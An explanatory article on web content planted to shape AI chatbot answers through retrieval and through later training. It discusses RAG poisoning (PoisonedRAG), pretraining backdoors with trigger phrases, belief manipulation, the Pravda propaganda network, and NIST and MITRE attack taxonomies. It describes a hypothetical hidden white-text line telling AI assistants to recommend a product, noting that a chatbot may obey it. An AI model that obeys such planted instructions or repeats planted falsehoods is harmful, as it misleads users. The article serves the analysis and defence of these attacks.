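# Web content planted for AI search answers that later enters training data

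## How web text reaches an AI answer

Planted content is text that someone puts on the public web to change the answers AI systems give. Its source may be a company that wants chatbots to recommend its product, or a government that wants to spread a story. The text can reach an answer by two routes. In the retrieval route, a chatbot with a search tool fetches the page when a user asks a question and uses the page's text as part of the input for its reply. In the training route, a developer has already copied the page into the model's training data, perhaps months earlier, and training on it has affected the model itself. The same page can take either route, and whoever wrote it has little control over which.

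### Training and weights

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer runs the model over a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, most of them from the web, and at each point adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that came next more probable. If thousands of pages give Paris as the capital of France, "Paris" becomes a very likely continuation of "The capital of France is". The model's knowledge of this fact consists of that high probability, and nobody records the fact separately.

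After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model on much smaller sets of examples, such as sample answers that people have written and people's judgements about which of two answers is better, until the text predictor behaves like an assistant. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes the raw internet text used in pretraining as large in quantity but low in quality, and fine-tuning sets as small but good. Outsiders have little opportunity to influence sample answers written to order, so a stranger's web page is more likely to reach the model through pretraining.

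Once training ends, the model's weights stay fixed. Every user's question runs through those same weights until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

### Crawling

Web text enters a corpus through crawlers, programs that fetch a page, store a copy and follow its links to other pages. AI companies run their own crawlers, and many corpora also draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl fetched 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts between 2 and 18 June, including pages at 479 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Common Crawl's October archive holds 2.16 billion pages.

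Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, and 100% for two others, DCLM and FineWeb, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). The big commercial developers mostly don't disclose what their training data consists of, so outsiders can't give the figure for the best-known chatbots.

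Developers filter archived web pages before adding them to a training corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how software extracts the main text from a page's code, identifies the language, applies rules of thumb about quality and removes near-duplicates. None of these steps checks whether the text is true. The researchers also traced a page of junk text generated by Nepenthes, a program that website owners run to trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated pages. Common Crawl captured the page in early 2025, and it appeared in the released version of FineWeb. This shows that one real page passed from a website into a corpus, but not whether any model learned anything from it.

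### Retrieval

A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training data end, and further training is slow and expensive. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, instead fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Roughly speaking, AI search products use the web in place of Wikipedia.

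First, a component called the retriever turns the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, and selects the few texts whose numbers are closest to the question's. It has learned to give similar numbers to a question and to texts relevant to it. The system then adds the selected texts to the prompt beside the question, and the model generates an answer. The model's context is all of its input for that answer, including the instructions, the question and the retrieved texts. The next user starts with a new context, and answering doesn't change the model's weights.

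Lewis and colleagues ran a neat test of how much the documents matter. They listed 82 political leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system questions of the form "Who is the President of Peru?" The weights stayed the same throughout. Only the copy of Wikipedia changed:

| Copy of Wikipedia | Correct for the 2016 leaders | Correct for the 2018 leaders |
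|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the documents changed the system's answers without retraining. The researchers presented this as an advantage because it makes a system easy to update. It also gives anyone who can add a document to the collection a way to influence the answers.

Part of an answer, even part of a single sentence, can still come from the model's weights rather than a retrieved page. On a standard set of search questions, the system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved passage contained it. When it wrote quiz clues about Hemingway, the retrieved passage seemed to matter mainly for the first word or so of a book title. A version with no retrieval, given the opening "The Sun", completed *The Sun Also Rises*. These models were small by present standards, and today's hold far more in their weights, so the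 proportions will have shifted.

### One formula for both routes

It helps to write this down. An answer y is a draw from the probability distribution

p(y | q, c; θ)

where q is the question, c the retrieved text and θ (theta) the weights. Lewis and colleagues write the generating half of their system in almost the same way. Because the model produces one token at a time, the expression is shorthand for a product:

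p(y | q, c; θ) = p(y₁ | q, c; θ) × p(y₂ | q, c, y₁; θ) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the question, the retrieved text c and what the model has already written. When a chatbot answers without searching, c is empty. Most systems draw tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and planted text works by making some of them more likely.

The public web enters this formula twice:

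c = R(q, the web today)

θ = T(the web up to some past date, plus other data)

R is retrieval, which selects a handful of pages to fit the question. T is the whole of training, including crawling and filtering. Retrieval changes c for one answer, but a change to θ during training affects all later answers from that model, including those given to people who never turn on search.

If the author deletes a planted page, it drops out of c as soon as the search tool stops finding it. Deleting it does not change θ, and Graf and colleagues note that repairing a corpus-level attack may mean training the model again from scratch. While the page is in c, it has a strong influence because it might be one of five or ten documents, all on the subject of the question. Its influence through θ is probably very weak, because it is one of billions of documents in T, nearly all of them about something else.

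### Poisoning, backdoors and belief manipulation

Poisoning means placing data where an AI system will take it in, so that the system misbehaves as the attacker wants. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example of an imagined attacker who wants a RAG system to answer "Tim Cook" to the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The attacker adds a text with that false claim to the collection the system searches. For the attack to work, the retriever must select the text for that question, and the model must give the false answer once the text is in its context. In one laboratory test, the researchers added five such texts per question to a collection of about 2.7 million clean ones, without access to the retriever, and got the answer they wanted for 97% of their target questions.

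All of that happened through c, so Vassilev and colleagues would not call it poisoning, a word they keep for interference with training. The broad sense of "poisoning" has the advantage of covering a page whichever way it reaches an AI answer.

Some poisoned text affects a model only if the model is trained on it. One example is text that creates a backdoor, a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a trigger phrase is present. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on corpora in which they had poisoned 0.1% of the text. In one experiment, the poisoned text was made-up chats in which the user's message contained the trigger and the reply was random characters. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the models produce gibberish in up to 100% of cases. Without the trigger,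 the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones, which makes such a backdoor hard to find for anyone who doesn't know the phrase.

They also suggest an almost legitimate use for it. A publisher could put the trigger on its own web pages so that a chatbot that retrieved them could not produce anything useful from them. In the formula, θ would contain the backdoor and c would contain the trigger, and neither would have any effect without the other.

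Belief manipulation needs no trigger. It is poisoning that makes a model favour a claim for all users. Zhang and colleagues taught models to prefer one product to another, as in the claim that HP printers are better than Epson printers, and to get facts wrong, as in the claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. They wrote 50 questions for each comparison, trained on 40 and kept 10 back for testing. An attack counted as a success if, with nothing retrieved,

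p(HP is better | q; θ) > p(Epson is better | q; θ)

on the questions they had kept back. Compared with clean models, the poisoned ones leaned consistently towards whichever side the researchers had picked. Someone who asks such a model about printers gets no warning sign, since the answer looks like any other product advice.

### The kettle page

Suppose someone announces on a web page that the Quellbrook kettle has won the 2026 Golden Spout Award for household safety. Neither the brand nor the award exists. The page is a few paragraphs of competently written product news, with no trigger or hidden instructions to machines.

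Today, a shopper asks a chatbot with search whether the Quellbrook is a safe kettle. The search tool finds the page, which has no competition on the subject, and the page goes into c. An answer that mentions the safety award becomes much likelier than it was:

p(y | q, c with the page; θ)

The weights are the same as yesterday. If the page disappears, so does the effect, once the search tool catches up.

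By next year a crawler has copied the page, the filters have let it through, and a developer has trained a new model, with weights θ′, on a corpus that includes it. Another shopper asks the same question with search switched off:

p(y | q, nothing retrieved; θ′)

If training on the page affected the model enough, the model is more likely to mention the award than if the page had never been written. This can happen even if the page is long gone.

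The first half has stronger evidence than the second because it has already happened, though with hot dogs rather than kettles. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes publishing an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that he had invented. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating his claims when asked. A Business Insider reporter tried to take the top spot by publishing her own page, but it didn't work. Germain guesses this was because several other pages had repeated his story by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

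The second half is more doubtful for a single page. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, far more than one kettle page. Copies and retellings would add to the count, as happened within days with Germain's joke.

The security writer Bruce Schneier discussed the same stunt in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), which opens by saying that creating a website is all it takes to poison training data. As an explanation of how the answers changed, this is almost certainly wrong, because a day is too short to train and release a new model. The planted article must have changed the answers through c rather than θ. However, the article and the coverage that followed are now on the public web, where crawlers gather text for later models, so they could still poison training data.

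Security researchers usually classify attacks by whether they occur at training time, when a developer is setting the model's weights, or at inference time, when the finished model is producing answers. The kettle page is a single text published once, but it could change one answer today through c and another next year through θ. It is therefore unclear which kind of attack it is, or whether it makes sense to choose between the two.

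## What counts as content planted for retrieval

The kettle page is an example of content planted for retrieval, a narrower category than planted content in general. A text belongs in it if it meets three conditions:

1. Anyone can open it on the public web, without a password or an invitation.
2. Someone put it there to change the answers of AI systems that search the web.
3. It contains a claim, a recommendation or a hidden instruction addressed to the machine.

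People can plant text on sites they don't own, for example in a product review, a forum comment or an edit to an encyclopedia. The text counts as planted even if its claim is true.

A reader can check the first and third conditions by opening the page, or its source code if the instruction is hidden. The second depends on the author's intent, which few authors state. Germain stated his because his hot dog article was a demonstration. Investigators of a propaganda network have to infer intent from indirect signs such as visitor numbers, page design and registration dates, and they can disagree about what these mean.

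### What the definition leaves out

Many companies run a chatbot over their own manuals, contracts and emails. An employee with a grudge could add a false document to those files, and the retriever would select it as it would a web page. The first condition excludes this case. Public crawlers can't log in to the company's system, so the document normally never enters a pretraining corpus. It could enter training data only if the company publishes the file by accident or trains a model on its own records.

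The second condition excludes attacks on a particular dataset. Carlini and colleagues (2023) describe two of them in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer who uses the list downloads whatever is at those addresses that day. If the owner of a domain has let it lapse by then, an attacker can buy it and put new material at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that in 2022, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images. The other attack uses the copies of Wikipedia that its operators release for download on a predictable schedule. An attacker makes a false edit shortly before the copying starts, so the released copy contains it even if volunteers undo the edit soon afterwards.

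Attackers of this sort know which dataset they are targeting, and sometimes the hour when its data will be collected. They don't care whether a search tool ever finds the text. Someone who plants text for retrieval wants a chatbot to find it when a user asks a relevant question, and may know nothing about datasets. Text planted for a dataset can also affect search answers, since a chatbot might fetch the false Wikipedia sentence during the short time it is live.

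Search engine optimisation (SEO) means adjusting a page so that search engines rank it higher. Its usual purpose is to attract human visitors, and a page optimised for this fails the second condition too. But AI search tools often start from an ordinary search engine's results, so a page that ranks high will also end up in chatbots' contexts, even if it was optimised for human visitors.

Honest errors also fail the second condition. A local newspaper that prints the wrong date for a festival may mislead a chatbot, but nobody planted the error. A blogger who believes the kettle page and repeats the news of the award hasn't planted anything either, even if the blogger copies it word for word. Whether a text is planted depends on who published it and why, which software can't determine from the words alone.

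### The Pravda network

The case that comes up most often in this field is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news. In *Portal Kombat* (2024), VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, described 193 linked sites. Its analysts had started from a single French-language site and followed shared servers, icons and page templates to the rest. They found three batches:

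- 147 local news portals for Russian and Ukrainian places, the oldest from March 2013, many of them full of sports results and festivals
- 41 sites for towns in Ukraine, registered from April 2022, soon after the Russian invasion
- five "pravda" sites, active from June 2023, for readers in France, Poland, Spain, the German-speaking countries, and Britain and the United States

The sites get all their content from software that copies posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translates them where necessary, sometimes poorly. One French article translated the surname of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column". The five newest sites published 152,464 articles in under three months.

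In the second part of its report, VIGINUM traced the network to TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, Crimea, and to its head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. The analysts suspected TigerWeb was working for a client they could not identify.

The network then grew. In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted 97 sites at 182 domains and subdomains. New sites were aimed at Africa, Asia, the Middle East and North America. The count included only the "pravda" part of the network, so it should be compared with the earlier figure of five sites rather than 193. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 150, but about 40 of those were Russian-language sites named after regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

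The American Sunlight Project's widely repeated estimate of more than 3.6 million articles a year comes from a 48-hour count at each of ten randomly chosen sites. They averaged 213.4 articles, and more than half of the total came from the Serbian-language site. Multiplying the average by 97 sites gives about 20,700 articles per 48 hours, but the researchers print 20,273, which is what 95 sites would give. This error matters much less than the chance involved in drawing such a small sample. The sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in two days, more than all ten sampled sites combined, so the researchers think their estimate is too low. NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) gives 3.6 million as the number of articles in 2024, which a sample from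 January and February 2025 can't establish. The estimate also counts many articles more than once, because the same one often appears on many sites.

### Evidence that machines are the audience

Hardly anyone reads the network's pages. VIGINUM reports about 154,000 visits to the five "pravda" sites in November 2023, or roughly three visits per article if the sites were still publishing at their summer rate. The newer sites drew far less traffic. The American Sunlight Project reports that the one for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. If the site was already publishing at the rate the project measured a few weeks later, it put out about fifty articles for every visit.

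The network's sites have no search box, pictures overlap, and scrolling sometimes stops working. Half of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the home pages had eight subscribers or fewer, and the dozen X accounts that still worked all followed one another. The researchers contrast this with the Russian state broadcaster RT, whose website is well designed, and argue that Russian propagandists will spend money to reach a human audience when they want one. They conclude that the network's most likely intended audience is automated.

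The traffic figures show that people aren't reading the pages. That doesn't prove the operators built the network for machines, and the timing argument for that claim is weak because Shevchenko was mass-producing websites long before ChatGPT. The American Sunlight Project dates the network's creation to February 2023, when the German site's domain was registered, three months after ChatGPT's release. But the Ukrainian town sites, which share its infrastructure and have almost the same design, began seven months before ChatGPT, and VIGINUM found that 25 of the oldest sites were registered on a single day in December 2013, less than three minutes apart.

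A web company paid by volume could also produce a network very like Pravda without considering AI at all. In SGDSN's *Guerre en Ukraine* (2025), a French government review of three years of Russian information operations, VIGINUM's analysts discuss a campaign of staged anti-Ukrainian demonstrations that almost nobody saw. They note that cheap operations like this let the people running them give their sponsors an impression of saturation. Nobody has shown that TigerWeb is paid by volume, but its client is unknown, so this explanation remains possible.

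Some of the material does reach people indirectly. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X. VIGINUM also found that the French site ranked poorly in Google for broad searches such as "France Ukraine" but could come first for narrow ones tied to the day's news, as it did for "leader palestine syndicate" in October 2023. This is ordinary SEO, and VIGINUM describes it as a way to reach a wide audience. It would also suit someone targeting chatbots, because a search tool that sends a narrow query about a recent event will find few competing pages.

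Sadeghi and Blachez quote a statement of intent from John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". So the idea was circulating among people who could have acted on it, though Dougan was not speaking for TigerWeb.

On the evidence, the expansion of 2024 and 2025, when the number of sites multiplied without attracting readers, was more likely than not aimed at AI systems. An AI audience does not explain the older sites well.

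### Which route the investigators have in mind

Investigators who think the network is aimed at machines disagree about how it is meant to affect them. The American Sunlight Project is mainly concerned with propaganda in the datasets developers use to build models, and its press release describes content flooding the training data, though its report also mentions search engine crawlers. Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network is infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data" to change their answers on topics in the news. In *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, DFRLab distinguishes retrieval from training. It classes the earlier investigations, including its own, as work on retrieval, then looks for the network's pages in Common Crawl and finds them.

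| Investigator | Size given | Apparent aim | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGINUM, February 2024 | 193 sites | Justify the war and denigrate Ukraine before a wide audience | None; the readers are people |
| SGDSN, February 2025 | Over 200 sites | Saturate the Ukrainian information space | None |
| American Sunlight Project, February 2025 | 97 sites, 182 domains and subdomains | Flood language models with pro-Russian content | Mainly training |
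| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 150 sites | Change chatbots' answers about the news | Retrieval |
| DFRLab, April 2026 | Millions of items | Shape language models' answers | Both |

DFRLab calls the AI motive almost certain. Its new technical evidence is that the network's sites publish sitemaps, lists of their pages that make them quick to crawl. Sitemaps help explain how the pages got into the archive, but they are weak evidence of motive, because any publisher who wants to appear in Google does the same.

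VIGINUM takes the most cautious position. Its report on AI and information manipulation, *Défis et opportunités de l'intelligence artificielle dans la lutte contre les manipulations*, cites NewsGuard's finding that some AI services use the network's sites as sources. The report discusses the pollution of training data as a separate problem and doesn't conclude that the network's operators intended either outcome.

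### "LLM grooming"

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM (large language model) grooming" for what it thought the network was doing. The researchers compare grooming to data poisoning and describe it as a more covert way into training datasets, which suggests that the term refers to training. Elsewhere in their report, they define it by the intention to make AI software more likely to repeat a certain narrative, which would also cover retrieval. They also cite a NewsGuard test in which chatbots repeated Russian falsehoods, and infer that the chatbots' training data probably contained Russian disinformation. However, a false answer from a chatbot that can search might have come from a page it had just fetched.

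Later writers stretched the term "grooming" further. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* mentions training data in its headline, but a few paragraphs later it includes NewsGuard's sentence about retrieved data. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* also presents NewsGuard's result as a finding about training. EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project against Russian disinformation, defines grooming as training models to reproduce manipulative narratives, but then describes it as injecting disinformation into chatbots' responses. The online journal Re: Russia keeps to the narrow meaning, the manipulation of training data.

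Danet's *LLM Grooming* (2025) at least makes clear that the term has two senses. The narrow sense is contaminating training corpora before a model's release, and the broad sense also includes malicious prompts and the exploitation of RAG after release. But Danet also writes that the model "statistically assimilates" planted narratives by either path. This is wrong for RAG, because retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. Riddle, another online journal about Russia, similarly describes "perpetually updating models" that gradually become convinced of a falsehood as they take in new material. But a released model does not update continually as the web does.

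The confusion matters in practice because a search company can block the network's domains today without affecting copies already in a training corpus. It also muddles the argument over whether grooming works. Alena Radina, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), suspects a moral panic and cites a study in which only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, compared with a third in NewsGuard's test. Neither figure, on its own, shows whether planted content affected a model's weights. "LLM grooming" is therefore most useful as a broad name for flooding the web with content meant to shape chatbots, provided that anyone who uses it also says which route they mean.

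### Hard cases

The second condition requires only that changing AI answers was one of the author's purposes. Most authors probably want human readers as well, since a company that writes a page for chatbots also benefits when a customer reads it. Whether the Pravda network meets the condition depends on what its operators intended, since its pages would be the same in any case. It does if Sadeghi and Blachez are right, even though some of its pages reach people through Wikipedia. If VIGINUM's first account was complete, the network is propaganda aimed at people, which search tools happen to pick up. If its operators cared only about training data, its pages would be planted content but not, strictly, content planted for retrieval.

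The inventor of the Quellbrook wants to sell kettles this year, never thought about training, and may not know that crawlers exist. The page still qualifies, because none of the conditions involve training.

Lawful marketing written for chatbots qualifies too. The American Sunlight Project compares the growing business of steering language models to the SEO trade of the 1990s, and distinguishes grooming from both by its malign intent. Intent is a reasonable basis for assigning blame, but it is hard to use for tracing what happens to a text. Suppose the Quellbrook really had won a safety award, and its maker published a page so that chatbots would mention the award. The retriever and the crawler would handle that page just as they handle the fraudulent one. The honest page is planted content, but it would be odd to call it poisoning, since a chatbot that repeats a true and relevant fact is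 working as it should.

A hidden instruction works differently from all of these. The kettle page might include a line, in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to recommend the Quellbrook over all other kettles. If a search tool fetches the page, that line goes into c alongside the developer's own instructions, and the model may obey it. In a pretraining corpus, the line is only a sample of text. Training on it might make the model slightly better at writing such lines, but the model wouldn't receive it as an instruction. The recommendation would probably carry over as, at most, a faint association between "Quellbrook" and "recommend", which an ordinary advertisement would have produced just as well.

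## What "training-time" and "inference-time" attacks are

Published definitions of "training-time" and "inference-time" attacks don't agree. A false document in a RAG collection counts as a training-time attack in some taxonomies and an inference-time attack in others.

### NIST's two stages

The usual reference is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2025 as AI 100-2 E2025. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The two stages are training, when a model learns its weights from data, and deployment, when the model is in use, perhaps inside a company's software or behind an online service.

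Training-time attacks interfere with a model's training, and NIST calls them poisoning. The attacker controls some of the training data in data poisoning and changes the model itself in model poisoning, for instance by offering other developers a doctored model to build on. Attacks on a finished model happen at the deployment stage. Vassilev and colleagues call them "deployment-time" attacks when the target is a predictive system, such as a spam filter, and "inference-time" attacks when it is a generative one, such as a chatbot. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, is an inference-time attack.

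Many inference-time attacks work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form's name field and the database runs it. The hidden line on the kettle page works in much the same way.

### Two names for control of a web page

Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities that an attacker on a generative system might have:

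- **Training data control:** inserting or changing some of the samples on which a developer trains the model
- **Resource control:** changing documents, web pages or other material that the model will take in at runtime, meaning while it is answering
- **Query access:** sending prompts to the model
- **Model control:** changing the model's weights

Resource control makes indirect prompt injection possible. In a direct prompt injection the user attacks the system, whereas in an indirect one a third party puts text where the system will pick it up, and the user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues mention chatbots that recommend fraudulent products as one possible result, which describes the Quellbrook case well.

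NIST also classifies the poisoning of a RAG knowledge base as a technique of indirect prompt injection. Its examples are the attack by Zou and colleagues, which could make a system name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, and a later method called Phantom that needs only one crafted document. NIST does not count knowledge base poisoning as data poisoning, which has its own entry in the part of the taxonomy on the supply chain of outside data, models and software that AI developers depend on.

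Calling it injection is also a little odd, because a text about Tim Cook running OpenAI gives the model no instructions. It counts as prompt injection because Vassilev and colleagues define the term by how the text enters the prompt. The attacker exploits a system that joins untrusted text to a more trusted party's prompt. Their glossary confusingly describes RAG as a way to modify a model's "internal knowledge" without retraining, though retrieval changes only the context.

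For someone who plants text on the public web, training data control and resource control both amount to the ability to edit a web page. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate data poisoning with an attacker buying lapsed domains that a dataset lists, and their definition of resource control also mentions changing web pages. Which term applies depends on whether a dataset builder or a chatbot then fetches the page, and the attacker may never find out.

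The taxonomy allows for an attack that spans both stages. Among attacks on predictive systems, only backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the later input. A backdoor attacker therefore has to act twice, whereas the person who wrote the kettle page acts once.

### How MITRE files the same page

Security teams also use *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US nonprofit MITRE keeps up to date. It groups attackers' techniques by tactic, which is the purpose a technique serves. The July 2026 data file has 16 tactics, none of which is a stage in a model's life. MITRE records life-cycle phases in the file, but attaches them to defences rather than attacks.

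Three techniques matter most for planted content:

| Technique | What the attacker does | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Manipulates data that a developer uses for training or fine-tuning | Persistence |
| Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | Writes content for a system to retrieve when users ask questions | Resource Development |
| RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Places content where a RAG system will index it | Persistence |

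Resource Development means preparation, and Persistence means keeping a foothold in a system. Writing the kettle page is therefore Retrieval Content Crafting, and getting it into a search tool's index is RAG Poisoning. MITRE puts RAG Poisoning and Training Data Poisoning under the same tactic, presumably because both have lasting effects. NIST separates them, classing Training Data Poisoning as an attack during training and RAG Poisoning as an attack during deployment.

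The name "Training Data Poisoning" is new. MITRE's older entry, *Poison Training Data*, describes attackers who alter a dataset or its labels to embed a vulnerability that a trigger activates later. This is a backdoor, which is a poor description of the kettle page. The July 2026 wording covers manipulation of training data more generally, including interference with how developers collect it, and lists biased behaviour as a possible result alongside backdoors. MITRE adds that the behaviour may persist in the model after the poisoned data is no longer accessible, as could happen if the kettle page's author deleted it.

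The retrieval entries fit the open web less well. For Retrieval Content Crafting, the attacker must get the content into "the victim's database", which sounds like a company's own files. Whoever wrote the kettle page has no particular victim in mind and doesn't break into any system. A newer technique in MITRE's file, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, does include search indexes among the sources that attackers can poison. But according to the same entry, text that an agent retrieves directly from the attacker's own website may count as Drive-by Compromise instead, which falls under a different tactic, Initial Access. The kettle page's category could therefore depend on whether an assistant took the text from an index or opened the live page, which the shopper would not notice.

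### Five criteria behind two labels

Unlike NIST, *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) lists the poisoning of a RAG knowledge base among training-time attacks, on the grounds that it attacks the model's dynamic "memory". Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, divide a system's life into eight stages, including one for retrieval and memory. They argue that "poisoning" is too coarse a term by itself, because an attacker might poison pretraining data, a RAG collection, a tool's description or a saved memory. They also distinguish an attacker who controls web pages that a system may later retrieve from one who can influence training data, though they allow that one person may be both.

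The disagreement probably arises because each label combines several criteria. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) defines inference-time attacks as those carried out through the model's input interface, during deployment, without access to the training pipeline or the weights. This definition combines the attack's route, its timing and a limit on the attacker's access. The researchers used it to exclude 414 types of training-phase attack from their taxonomy.

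*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats when adversaries interact with the system as a separate matter. But it defines training-time attacks as changes to the data or the training process during training, and inference-time attacks as the use of crafted queries. The kettle page fits neither definition, because its author sends no queries and finished the page before the training run began.

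The two labels run together at least five criteria:

1. **When the attacker acts:** before a developer trains the model, or after its release
2. **What the attacker controls:** training data, a web page, a prompt or the model itself
3. **Which process takes the text in:** training, or the retrieval and reading that go into one answer
4. **Where the influence stays:** in the weights, in the context, or in some store that feeds the context
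5. **When harm appears:** how soon, and at what stage, someone gets a bad answer

In textbook cases, the criteria mostly give the same classification, so the two kinds of attack are easy to tell apart. Someone who slips bad examples into a fine-tuning set acts before training, controls training data, relies on training to take the examples in, and leaves the influence in the weights. Someone who types a jailbreak acts after release, controls a prompt, and affects only that conversation's context.

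The timing of harm is the weakest of the five, because a model harms nobody until someone runs it. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge this for attacks that disrupt the service a predictive system provides. They write that such an attack may start at either stage, but people typically feel its effects at deployment. The stage at which harm appears therefore barely distinguishes one attack from another, though the date can differ a great deal.

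### The kettle page under the five criteria

Here is the plain version of the page, with its false award and no hidden line:

| Criterion | Through retrieval | Through training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | The day the page goes up | The same day | One answer |
| What the attacker controls | One web page | The same page | One answer |
| Which process takes the text in | Search and retrieval | Crawling, filtering and training | Two answers |
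| Where the influence stays | The context of one conversation | The weights of a later model | Two answers |
| When harm appears | Today, while a chatbot is in use | Perhaps next year, while a chatbot is in use | Two dates, one stage |

Each criterion about the attacker has a single answer. The answers differ only for what happens after publication, in other people's software. The training column applies only if the page passes a developer's filters and training on it has a usable effect on the model.

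NIST's terms are hard to apply to such a page, even where they call for a single answer. The page is published after today's model was trained but before the next one is, so whether its author acted "before training" depends on the model. Likewise, the author's control of the page counts as resource control for today's chatbot and as training data control for next year's.

### Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal

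Input to a live system has become training data before. Vassilev and colleagues describe three real poisoning attacks in which the attackers sent their material to a system already in use.

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. MITRE attributes the attack to users of the message board 4chan, who coordinated to send Tay abusive tweets until it produced similar language for other people. Microsoft took Tay down within 24 hours. At about the same time, according to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers made several large attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter as it learned. They sent millions of emails to get the filter to let later malicious emails through. Another target was VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files. Someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's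 files for ransom, so that the service would misclassify that family.

Vassilev and colleagues class all three as poisoning, which in their terms makes them training-time attacks, because the systems went on to learn from the attackers' input. In their timing and means, all three look like deployment-time attacks, since the systems were live and the attackers controlled only ordinary input: tweets, emails and uploaded files.

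Their formal definition classifies an attack by the stage at which someone mounts it, but in practice they seem to classify it by the process that takes in the material. This is why they count planting a false document in a RAG collection as an inference-time attack, even if it happens months before anyone asks the relevant question. The system takes in the document while answering.

For Gmail and VirusTotal, the influence fairly clearly stayed in the classifiers, which their operators continuously updated on newly received samples. Where it stayed in Tay is less clear. Vassilev and colleagues describe real-time updates based on Tay's interactions with users, and MITRE writes that conversations could directly influence it. Neither account specifies whether the updates changed Tay's weights or added phrases to a store that it drew on, and either kind of update could have ruined a chatbot within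 a day.

The attackers in these cases relied on continuous updating, which made the training and deployment stages overlap. Today's chatbots don't learn from the pages their search tools fetch, and the model that eventually trains on the kettle page may belong to another company.

The benefit to the attacker also differs. The Gmail attackers gained little from how the filter sorted their millions of decoy emails and mainly wanted to change how it would sort later ones. The kettle page could benefit whoever planted it through retrieval and again through training. These cases are therefore precedents for input becoming training data, but not for the same text being useful to an attacker in both ways.

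### Search indexes and saved memory

Planted text can also stay influential for weeks or months without any training. One place where this happens is a search index, an organised store of pages that a crawler fetched earlier. A search tool typically looks through an index rather than the live web, so the earlier formula for retrieved text, c = R(q, the web today), was a simplification. It's closer to

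c = R(q, I)

where I is the index, built from the web as the crawler last saw it. After the author deletes the kettle page, it can still supply answers from I until the search company updates its copy, with no change to θ.

An attack can therefore persist without changing the weights. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) allows for this by listing an attack's stage and its persistence in separate columns of a table. However, the table's entries class prompt injection as a transient attack at inference and poisoning as a persistent attack at learning. A false page in a search index would need to be classed as a persistent attack at inference.

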